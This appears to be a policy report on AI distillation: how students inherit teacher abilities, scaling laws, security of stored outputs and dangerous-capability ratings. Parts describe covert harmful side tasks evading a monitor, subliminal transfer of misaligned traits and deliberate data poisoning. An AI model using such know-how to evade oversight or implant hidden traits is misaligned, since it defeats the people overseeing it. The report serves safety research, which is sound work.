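American officials and companies treat a model's text outputs as enough to copy frontier ability. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, calls adversarial distillation a strategic vulnerability for American AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is more cautious in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), writing that the student's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs it gets and the computing power available to train it.

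To test how much the type of text matters, OpenAI trained copies of the same student on either the teacher's exact reasoning or summaries with the final answers. 新智元 reports that the students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, and according to O'Shei they were still ahead after light reinforcement learning. If this advantage is general, hiding the reasoning removes a valuable part of what a student could learn.

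*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, after further reinforcement learning, distilling from text that is easy to get from current services gave the same gains as distilling from full hidden reasoning.

The disagreement is largely about what happens after distillation. A student trained only on summaries starts behind, but enough reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may close the gap. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, which may not have been enough to show this. The subject may matter too, since cybersecurity tasks differ from the reasoning tests in most academic work. Hidden reasoning should be an obstacle for a company without much computing power, but probably not for a well-funded laboratory that already does large-scale reinforcement learning.

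Visible text can also be made more useful for training. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, had two large open models expand on the steps of their own short solutions, then trained students with 7 and 8 billion weights on the result, without using logits or hidden reasoning. The students scored highest in 14 of 16 comparisons on mathematics and programming. All the rival methods also used text, so the comparisons don't show how far these students would trail one trained with logits.

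The evidence suggests that a student model learns less from text than from the same number of tokens with probabilities, but that extra text and training make up at least part of the difference. For small models, this agrees with the earlier experiments in which students learned from finished answers alone. Distillers can gain something useful without logits, so a security plan that protects only logits would miss most of the risk.

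### Protecting stored teacher outputs

An internal store of teacher outputs is more useful to a thief than anything the campaigns collected from outside. It can contain the complete reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic now hide from customers, and sometimes the teacher's probabilities as well. The prompts are also better, since the people who chose them know what a student model needs. For a job of 10 billion tokens, the text takes up 40 GB, or about ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. It fits on a memory stick, and copying it could save a competitor most of the effort that MiniMax spent on its campaign.

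The usual defences would not detect the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI look for distillation in requests to their models, but reading a file involves no request. The teacher's logs record that an approved job collected the answers, but not how many teams later copied the file.

Such files probably move more freely inside a company than weights do. RAND's SL2 rules already require the company to track every copy of the weights, while these files look like any other training data. Teams have good reason to share them, since running a frontier teacher over 10 billion tokens again would be expensive. Product teams may also hold teacher outputs without recognizing them as such. Amazon Bedrock accepts logs of a teacher's earlier answers as distillation data, so a company's ordinary customer logs can also be used for distillation.

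Licensing a model can also leave another company with copies of its outputs. Even if Apple never received Gemini's weights, it may hold large files of Gemini's answers, perhaps with the reasoning, and Google depends on Apple to protect them.

A stolen file is still worth less than the stolen teacher, because the thief needs a starting model and enough computing power to train it, and the resulting student is usually weaker than the teacher. But if the company used the file to train a model for phones, a thief with a larger starting model could use it to train a much stronger one. The company should therefore base the file's level of protection on the teacher and the subject matter, even if it plans to publish the student.

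Ordinary answers on everyday subjects, like those customers already receive, need the least protection, although a large collection of them still has value. Complete reasoning and top-k logits from a frontier teacher need much more, as do the teacher's grades of a student's answers, the kind of output that DeepSeek sought from Claude.

Training the student inside the protected zone solves much of this problem, because the saved outputs then stay behind the same border as the weights. The data volumes already favour this for a teacher at SL4. Copies that have to leave should have a named owner and a deletion date. The company can also make them less valuable by removing data the team does not need, such as the reasoning if it trains only on final answers, or the other 84 scores of a top-100 list if it uses the corrected top-16 loss.

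## How much of the teacher's ability does the student keep?

In published cases, distillation closes roughly a third to nine tenths of the gap between student and teacher in mathematics and coding, and much less of it in factual knowledge. It closes more of the gap for larger students. There is too little evidence on long autonomous work to make a similar estimate.

### The share of the gap recovered

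A student's final score mixes what it learned from the teacher with what it could already do. A better measure compares its gain with the gain that was possible:

share of the gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Li and colleagues use the gap recovery rate to measure how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps. It is 0 if distillation changes nothing and 1 if the student reaches the teacher's score.

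The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives a measured example. The team started with a student of 8 billion weights that had already trained on teacher-written answers, then continued its training in two separate runs, one with on-policy distillation and one with reinforcement learning. Both runs used only mathematics and coding prompts. The team used two teachers for its small models, with 32 billion and 235 billion weights, and did not specify which one taught this student, so the table includes both.

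| Test | Before | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Teacher (32 / 235 billion) | Share recovered by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 55.0 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 81.4 / 85.7 | 73% / 63% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 42.8 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 72.9 / 81.5 | 75% / 59% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 65.7 / 70.7 | 77% / 64% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 68.4 / 71.1 | 60% / 50% |
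| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 90.9 / 92.7 | 42% / 30% |

On AIME 2024, the student gained 19.4 points, closing 73% of its initial 26.4-point gap with the smaller teacher. Distillation took 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 and produced a smaller gain on every test. This comparison excludes the cost of training the teacher, which a company has already paid if it built the teacher for other reasons.

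The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. On MATH-500, the student started 4.8 points behind the smaller teacher, so a single point changes the share by about 20 percentage points. The shares in the table also leave out whatever this student had already gained from training on the teacher's text. The share can be negative, as it was for the 1.5-billion-weight model that lost its reinforcement-learning gains when distilled from a slightly stronger teacher.

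A gain can also mean that the student has become more reliable rather than more capable. The Qwen Team found that the student solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts before distillation, and 28 after it. On AIME 2025, the number rose from 25 to 26. Most of the 19-point gain therefore came from problems the student could already solve occasionally.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small students. Distillation raised every student's average first-try accuracy, but not above the accuracy the same student had reached on any test with 32 to 48 tries before distillation. The hardest test, AIME 2026, was a partial exception. A student with 4 billion weights did clearly better over many tries after distillation than before, so it probably learned to solve some new problems. A student with 0.6 billion weights did worse over many tries than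 before. Where answers are easy to check, anyone who can run the original small model many times may get much of the benefit without a teacher.

### Apple's scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested at Apple how the result depends on the size of the student, the amount of training and the quality of the teacher. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They fitted this formula for the student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text:

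Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / Nₛ^α + B / Dₛ^β)^γ

Here Lₛ and Lₜ are the losses of the student and teacher, Nₛ is the number of weights in the student, and Dₛ is the number of tokens it trains on with the teacher. L₀ is the loss the student would reach after ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%.

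The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with no limit on either would match its teacher. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves. Past a certain point, they grow faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to the difference in learning ability between the two models, which depends on training as well as size.

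They also conclude that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, and that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data, though larger students need more. Distillation therefore makes sense when the teacher already exists or will train several students, as at a frontier company. A company that wants one small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly.

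Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers at Princeton, with 0.7 to 8 billion weights and 10 to 300 billion tokens of training, and used each one to teach the same 1.7-billion-weight student. They found the capacity gap again. The strongest teacher improved the student's results on 15 tests by an average of 2.8%, while a teacher of the student's own size, trained on as much text as the strongest, improved them by 4.3%.

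Their results also support the claim that only the teacher's loss matters for text like the training data, but not for other text. Three of their teachers, with 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion weights, had almost the same perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), between 10.0 and 10.3. All three improved the student's perplexity on text like the training data by 3.0 to 3.3%. On other kinds of text the improvement ranged from 5.4 to 7.6%, and the smallest of the three teachers produced the largest improvement. A company that chooses a teacher by its loss alone could therefore miss differences in what the student can do.

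In these experiments, distillation closed only a small part of the gap between student and teacher. After ordinary training, the student's perplexity was 12.2, against 6.8 for the strongest teacher. Distillation from that teacher lowered the student's perplexity by 4%, to about 11.7, which closed 9% of the gap. The student trained on only 50 billion tokens, and a longer run might close more.

*KDFP* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In runs with the open Pythia models, the best average score fell by 1.3% when a teacher with 6.9 billion weights replaced one with 2.8 billion. Training on five times as much text left the score 2.1% below its earlier peak.

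### A similar law for on-policy distillation

Apple's law covers only off-policy training, as Song and Zheng point out. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, fitted a separate law for on-policy distillation, using 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and a mixture of school and competition mathematics:

1 − Gₛ = 0.97 × Nₛ^(−0.30) × Nₜ^(0.27) × (1 − Gₜ)^(0.95)

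Gₛ and Gₜ are the fractions of problems that the student and teacher solve, and Nₛ and Nₜ are their sizes in billions of weights. For a 7-billion-weight student and a 3-billion-weight teacher that solves 73.6% of the problems, the formula gives a student score of 79.5%. The student solved 80.3%, well above its teacher. Doubling the student's size while keeping the same teacher removes about a fifth of the student's errors.

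The formula treats a teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size, because extra teacher size stopped helping in the experiments. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion weights, started at roughly 16% and peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-weight teacher, but at only 37.7% with a 14-billion-weight one. It therefore closed just over 40% of the gap to the first teacher and about 30% of the gap to the second.

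This seems to conflict with Qwen3, where a much larger teacher improved the student more than reinforcement learning did. The results probably differ because Bao and colleagues trained every teacher on the same 14,800 problems they later used for distillation, so a large teacher had little extra knowledge to offer a small student. They also capped answers at about 2,000 tokens and ran each teacher-student pair once. Their law is good evidence that size alone does not make a teacher useful, but it only weakly supports the claim that a frontier teacher is no better than a small one.

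### Student size and distance from the teacher

Student size has a large effect. Meng and colleagues trained two students with the same 8-billion-weight teacher and the corrected top-16 loss. The 4-billion-weight student recovered 90% of the gap in mathematics, and the 1.7-billion-weight student recovered 37%.

The Qwen Team's five finished students show where the decline sets in.

| Test | Teacher, 235 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.6 billion |
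|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 36.8 | 15.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 33.2 | 12.3 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software tools) | 70.8 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 78.7 | 71.7 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 51.8 | 35.9 |

Going from a student with 14 billion weights to one with 4 billion lowers the AIME 2025 score by under 5 points, but going from 4 billion to 1.7 billion lowers it by almost 29. Regional knowledge scores fall by about 10 points at each step. Reasoning skill holds up well down to a certain size and then drops sharply, while factual knowledge declines gradually. These scores also depend on how the team pre-trained each model, so they do not isolate the effect of the teacher.

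How closely the teacher's reasoning resembles the student's also matters. Li and colleagues trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on each of two teachers with 4 billion weights and broadly similar scores. One was a base model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, and the other was Qwen3's finished model with extended reasoning turned off. The student learned consistently more from the first, whose most likely next tokens matched its own more often. The student and the second teacher agreed more often later in training, but the student never made up the difference.

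Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, found that a teacher solves far fewer problems when it has to continue a student's half-finished solution than when it starts from scratch. They therefore trained a 4-billion-weight teacher to rescue such solutions, and let it write short passages of the student's answers during distillation. The average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-weight student on eight mathematics tests rose from 22.5% to 39.4% with standard on-policy distillation, and to 47.7% with the prepared teacher. A rival method that let an unprepared teacher write passages reached 45.4%, so most of the gain over standard distillation came from the passages. When a student keeps only a small share of its teacher's ability, the cause can therefore be the teaching method as well as the limits of a small model.

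### Which abilities transfer best

The students DeepSeek trained on R1's written answers in January 2025 are old, but the data on them is unusually complete because the *Qwen3 Technical Report* tests both the teacher and its students. The starting scores in the table come from the ordinary chat versions of the same Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 models. These scores are stand-ins, since DeepSeek began from the versions without chat training. The share recovered is in brackets.

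| Test | R1 | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 6.3 → 50.4 (60%) | 15.2 → 69.7 (84%) | 18.8 → 72.6 (88%) |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 2.7 → 27.8 (37%) | 13.6 → 44.5 (55%) | 12.8 → 49.6 (64%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.3 | 10.8 → 42.5 (59%) | 21.9 → 45.5 (56%) | 26.4 → 54.5 (74%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.5 | 32.8 → 49.0 (42%) | 45.5 → 59.1 (52%) | 49.5 → 62.1 (57%) |
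| MMLU-Redux | 92.9 | 61.7 → 66.4 (15%) | 80.0 → 84.1 (32%) | 83.9 → 88.2 (48%) |
| INCLUDE | 82.7 | 34.0 → 34.5 (1%) | 63.5 → 59.7 (−20%) | 67.5 → 68.0 (3%) |

The AIME 2025 results are the more trustworthy of the two mathematics rows because that contest took place after DeepSeek released the students. The shares are about 25 points lower than for AIME 2024, whose problems were already public.

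Even so, mathematics and coding transferred much better than general knowledge, and regional knowledge hardly transferred at all. A plausible reason is that a written solution demonstrates a method that applies to many other problems, while a fact helps only with questions about that fact. It may also matter that R1's solutions could have included only a tiny part of what R1 knew. GPQA's graduate-level science questions need both knowledge and reasoning, and their shares fall in between.

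The training also damaged some abilities. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, below both the ordinary chat model (79.5) and the teacher, R1 (83.3).

Two 2026 studies support the distinction between methods and facts. The first, *MedPsy*, trained three medical models with 4 billion weights each on answers to the same 170,000 prompts, changing only which model or models wrote the answers. The students' average scores on multiple-choice and similar medical tests differed by at most 0.41 points, but their scores on HealthBench, which grades free-form health advice, differed by 11 points. The choice of teacher changed how the students answered patients far more than what they knew about medicine.

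*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) starts from a model that scored only 40.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU after half its weights were pruned. Training it on the teacher's reasoning for one narrow task restored some of its general knowledge, but training it only on the teacher's final labels did not reliably protect that knowledge. So a company that trains a student on a teacher's full reasoning may pass on more than the ability to do the intended task.

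### Long autonomous work

An AI agent that works for hours on a software project takes hundreds of steps, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Exposure bias should therefore do more harm here than in a short answer. According to imitation-learning theory, the total harm can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 could make it 100 times as large. On-policy training reduces this problem if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, but results from Ma and colleagues cast doubt on the teacher's ability to do so even in short mathematics problems.

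The best published results come from students as large as their teachers. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, the merged model roughly matched its coding specialist. This shows that skills for long agentic tasks can pass from one model to another, but not that a smaller model would keep them. Most of the 2026 frontier projects that Hugging Face reviewed have the same limitation.

The Qwen3 students with as few as 4 billion weights kept nearly all of their teacher's skill at calling software tools. However, that test consists of short exchanges, and a model that reliably chooses the right tool can still lose track of a day-long project. The largest gap in the evidence is whether a small student keeps a frontier teacher's ability to work for hours.

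### How far small models trail the frontier

The gap between small and frontier models varies so much by task that a single number would mislead. In results the Qwen Team published in May 2025, its 8-billion-weight student scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than OpenAI's o1, a frontier model from the previous December (76.0 against 74.3). By that test, the student trailed the frontier by five months or less. But it was 12 points behind o1 on AIME 2025 and 16 points behind on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the report on most tests, by 13 points in programming, 19 on AIME 2025 and 22 on GPQA-Diamond.

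More recent figures are scarce. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, on LiveBench questions that were still in use in August 2026. Opus was 39 points ahead in competition mathematics, 30 in matching the columns of two tables, 24 in sorting words into hidden groups and 23 in spatial reasoning. These gaps are probably larger than usual because the researchers were looking for tasks on which the two models differed. Both models are about a year old. Anthropic has not said that Haiku 4.5 learned from Opus 4.5, so the comparison shows the gap between a large and a small model but not how much ability distillation preserves.

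These figures are too old and too selective to support an estimate in months for the end of 2026. A developer can make a much better estimate for its own student by running the student, the teacher and its earlier frontier models on the same unpublished tasks. The comparison with earlier models matters as much as the share recovered, because a student that closes only 40% of the gap to a very strong new teacher may still be more capable than the frontier model its developer was guarding a year before.

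## Do dangerous abilities pass to the student, and can they be left out?

Many small models now have dangerous abilities, according to their developers' own tests, but those tests do not show how much distillation contributed. A company that wants to keep such an ability out of a student can filter the teacher's outputs, which is unreliable, or remove the ability from the teacher first. The second method has worked in experiments, but only on models with 2 billion weights or fewer. Distillation also tends to preserve a teacher's skills better than its refusals of harmful requests.

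### How Anthropic rated Claude Haiku

Anthropic and OpenAI test new models before release for abilities that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. A model that reaches a company's threshold gets stronger safeguards.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the lower of the two sets of safeguards it then used. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels. In biology, the higher set, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological weapons. Anthropic's two latest larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had ASL-3 safeguards.

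Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 compares it with Claude Sonnet 4, an older and larger model that Anthropic had released at ASL-2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Reading scientific figures (FigQA) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
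| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 in software and trailed it in hacking and on most of the biology tests. The two long virology tasks show that a single test can mislead. Haiku did clearly better than Sonnet 4 on the first but got less than a third of its score on the second. Most of the difference on each task came from the part on designing sequences. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 did not need ASL-3.

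Anthropic had less evidence for this decision than for a frontier model. It ran only automated tests, with no trials of whether people do better with the model's help, and no government partner tested Haiku before release. But it did test versions trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests, and reported the version with the highest scores. This is the right approach for a security decision, because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

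A year later, in October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest Claude model. Anthropic (2026) treats it as meeting an equivalent threshold, CB-1, which covers models that can substantially help people with only basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or beat Claude Sonnet 5 and fell short of Claude Opus 5. It has the same biological and chemical safeguards as both models.

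Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, is also at CB-1 and is much closer to the frontier. It scored close to Claude Opus 5.5 on three tests related to this threshold, and 167.93 against 169.12 on an index that combines many ability tests. However, it has only the safeguards of Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also restrict some biology research. Anthropic gave the two models different safeguards because it judged Sonnet 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons, which takes rare expertise.

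### How OpenAI rated its cheaper and faster models

OpenAI's equivalent rating is High, one level below Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help.

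In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's Instant models, which answer quickly with little reasoning, to be rated High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results from a cyber range of 13 simulated break-ins. A model passed a break-in if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
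| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 | 76.9% |

OpenAI ran these tests at a much higher reasoning effort than customers get from GPT-5.5 Instant, to find its maximum ability. The biology rating was more precautionary. The model beat the typical expert on virology questions and narrowly passed a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge if its refusals counted as correct. It fell short of the expert benchmark on the other two tests.

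Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same ratings to the whole GPT-5.6 family: Sol, then the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On 63 hard hacking challenges, Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Even Luna exceeded the High threshold. OpenAI tested only Sol for the Critical level and applied the result to the other two because they are smaller and weaker at hacking.

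That inference is reasonable, but a smaller model sometimes scores higher than a larger one. Terra scored highest of the three on the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, at 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test on predicting the properties of RNA sequences. A developer that tests only the teacher could miss a strength like this in the student.

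In August, OpenAI gave High ratings to updated versions of Sol and Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The update also gave free users a new default model, so anyone can now use a High-rated model without paying. The paid versions are getting cheaper too (Pogorelec, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*).

The rating rose again in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reach Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Only Astra, the stronger of the two, reached High in AI self-improvement. Four months earlier, the GPT-5.6 version of Sol was below Critical.

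OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and first treated an Instant model that way ten months later. In cybersecurity, the gap was about three months, counting from GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic first used ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Haiku reached the equivalent threshold 17 months later, though part of the delay was because Anthropic released no new Haiku for a year. Judging by these dates, a company has months rather than years before its small models need the safeguards that its best model needs now.

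### Why these ratings do not show that distillation passed on the ability

Neither company has said that any of these models is a student of a particular larger one. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but also for Opus 5.5, so the listing does not distinguish a student from a teacher. A small model can also learn biology from the web and hacking through its own reinforcement learning.

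Developers can also raise ratings as a precaution, without a matching rise in ability. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, yet the model has the same biological safeguards as Opus 5.

The clearest evidence would be a dangerous-ability test that compares a known student model with its teacher and with itself before distillation. Such results are rare. Kamath and colleagues tested the Gemma 3 models, which are documented students, on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and judged their knowledge to be low. That result dates from early 2025 and covers models with at most 27 billion weights, and the report does not give the teacher's scores.

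A student with a dangerous ability needs the same protection wherever the ability came from, but the origin matters to a developer that wants to leave the ability out.

### Which dangerous abilities are likely to transfer

In published results, students recover much more of the teacher's skill in mathematics and coding than of its factual knowledge. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, hacking should transfer well, since it depends heavily on programming and reasoning about how a system works. Biological weapons work should transfer less completely because it depends more on specialised facts and laboratory experience, although a student can search for facts it lacks.

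The ratings only partly fit this prediction. Haiku 4.5 was further behind Sonnet 4 in hacking than in most biology tests, but nobody knows whether Haiku 4.5 is a student, and if it is, its teacher may not have been Sonnet 4.

A clearer pattern is that small models do worst on long tasks. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant significantly less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking in cybersecurity because it did poorly on tasks with many steps. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended biology research. These results suggest that small models most lack the ability to do sustained work, which published distillation experiments have barely tested.

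Short tests may therefore overstate how dangerous a small model is when it works alone. They better measure how much it can help a skilled person who plans the work and gives it one step at a time.

Acting covertly also seems to be harder for a small model. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. On one test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts, so the difference reflects willingness as well as ability.

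### Filtering the teacher's outputs

The obvious way to leave out a dangerous ability is to remove prompts and answers on dangerous subjects before the student trains. A company should do this, because it takes little work and the student then gets no direct instruction in those subjects, but it is unreliable for several reasons.

Filters for dangerous answers make mistakes. If a distillation job collects 10 million answers and 1% of them touch on a dangerous subject, a filter that catches 99% of those still leaves 1,000 in the training set. A stricter filter would miss fewer but would also remove more ordinary biology or security text, which makes the student worse at legitimate work.

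A filter that reads only the text doesn't check the teacher's probabilities. A list of the teacher's 100 most likely tokens at each position includes at least 99 that the teacher could have written but did not. Most of these are harmless, but they give the student information that no reader of the text would see.

The most serious problem is that a student can learn things that no single example contains. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise handwritten 3s from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported that harmless-looking answers from a strong model can also pass harmful skills to a weaker one. A filter that judges each answer separately cannot prevent this, so the developer has to test the finished student even after filtering.

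Filtering works better when the student starts from random weights and never sees the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt. These models trained without a teacher, so the experiment does not show whether a teacher's probabilities on the remaining text would pass on some of the knowledge.

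### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait even through data with no visible connection to it. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write thousands of number sequences. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, GPT-4.1 nano answered "owl" 12% of the time before training on the owl-loving teacher's numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

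The researchers repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. Their teacher had trained on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. The student still gave malicious or similarly misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Language models could not reliably detect the trait in the data.

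The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen model. The trait also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which have the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the shared weights and L a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. The teacher takes a small step εΔ, where Δ = −∇L(θ₀). For any input x, its output changes by about εJΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output for x responds to each weight. The student then takes one step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is:

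student's step = ηε JᵀJΔ

The resulting change in L is approximately:

∇L · (student's step) = −ηε ‖JΔ‖²

This is never positive, so imitating the teacher cannot weaken the trait on any input. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two outputs no longer equals εJΔ, and L may rise or fall. The calculation covers only one very small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be negligible for most inputs.

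An experiment on handwritten digits showed that abilities can transfer this way too. The teacher was a small network with three extra outputs unrelated to recognising digits. The student was trained only to match those outputs on images of random noise. When it shared the teacher's starting weights, it then recognised more than half of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

Later work found that the effect is fragile in some settings. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a small number of "divergence tokens", where a teacher with a different trait would have written something else. Excluding these tokens from the loss removed most of the effect. Small changes such as rewording the prompts also usually suppressed it.

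Other research suggests that a shared starting point is not always necessary. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected examples from ordinary datasets to give models hidden preferences, and the same examples worked on models with different designs. Unlike in the original experiment, the researchers chose the data deliberately, so the result is a stronger warning about tampering with training data than about accidents during ordinary distillation.

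A smaller student that starts from random weights does not meet the original condition of sharing a starting point with its teacher. Specialists that a company merges into one model usually do, since they come from the same base model. If one specialist has picked up a bad habit, the merged model could inherit it through ordinary mathematics or coding answers. Students pruned from the teacher's weights share part of its starting point, so this intermediate case deserves a test. However, the main language-model experiments tested preferences and attitudes, and they give little evidence that detailed knowledge of a subject such as virology would pass through unrelated text.

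### Removing the ability before distilling

A more promising method is to remove the ability from the teacher first, so that less of it appears in the teacher's outputs. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a particular ability from a trained model while keeping the others. The usual methods mostly teach the model not to show the ability, so a few steps of extra training on the subject can restore it.

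Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed that poor unlearning methods are not the only cause of this weakness. They trained a reference model that had never seen the unwanted material, then trained a model that had seen it to match the reference model's outputs almost exactly. The two models now behaved alike, but the second picked up the unwanted ability much faster. A student with random starting weights, after training on the same outputs, picked it up about as slowly as the reference model did.

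The difference comes from the student's starting weights. The model trained on the material kept the ability in its weights, while the randomly initialised student had only the outputs to learn from. Lee and colleagues describe this as transferring the behaviour and leaving the hidden ability behind.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It has three steps:

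1. **Unlearn.** Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. **Add noise.** Make a damaged copy with weights (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN, where θᵤ is the unlearned model's weights, N is a set of random starting weights and β sets the size of the noise.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the outputs of the unlearned model.

The number α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the copy keeps all the unlearned model's weights, and a little training can restore the ability. At 1, the copy's weights are entirely random, and it needs the most training to repair. A developer can therefore choose how much computing power to spend on making the ability hard to recover.

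In one test, researchers used UNDO to remove Korean from a small model that knew both Korean and English. In another, they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction. They then retrained each model on the removed material and measured how quickly the ability returned. At UNDO's strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60 to 80% of the computing power needed to train that model and required labels for 0.01% of the original training data.

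The saving is largest for a company that already has a teacher and plans to train a student from random weights. It would pay for the distillation anyway, so the only extra work is to unlearn the ability in a copy of the teacher and test the result. That copy is another set of near-frontier weights to guard, so it should stay in the protected zone.

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on questions from WMDP, a benchmark that uses related knowledge as a proxy for knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. UNDO made the removed knowledge harder to restore in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. Nobody appears to have published a test on a frontier-size teacher.

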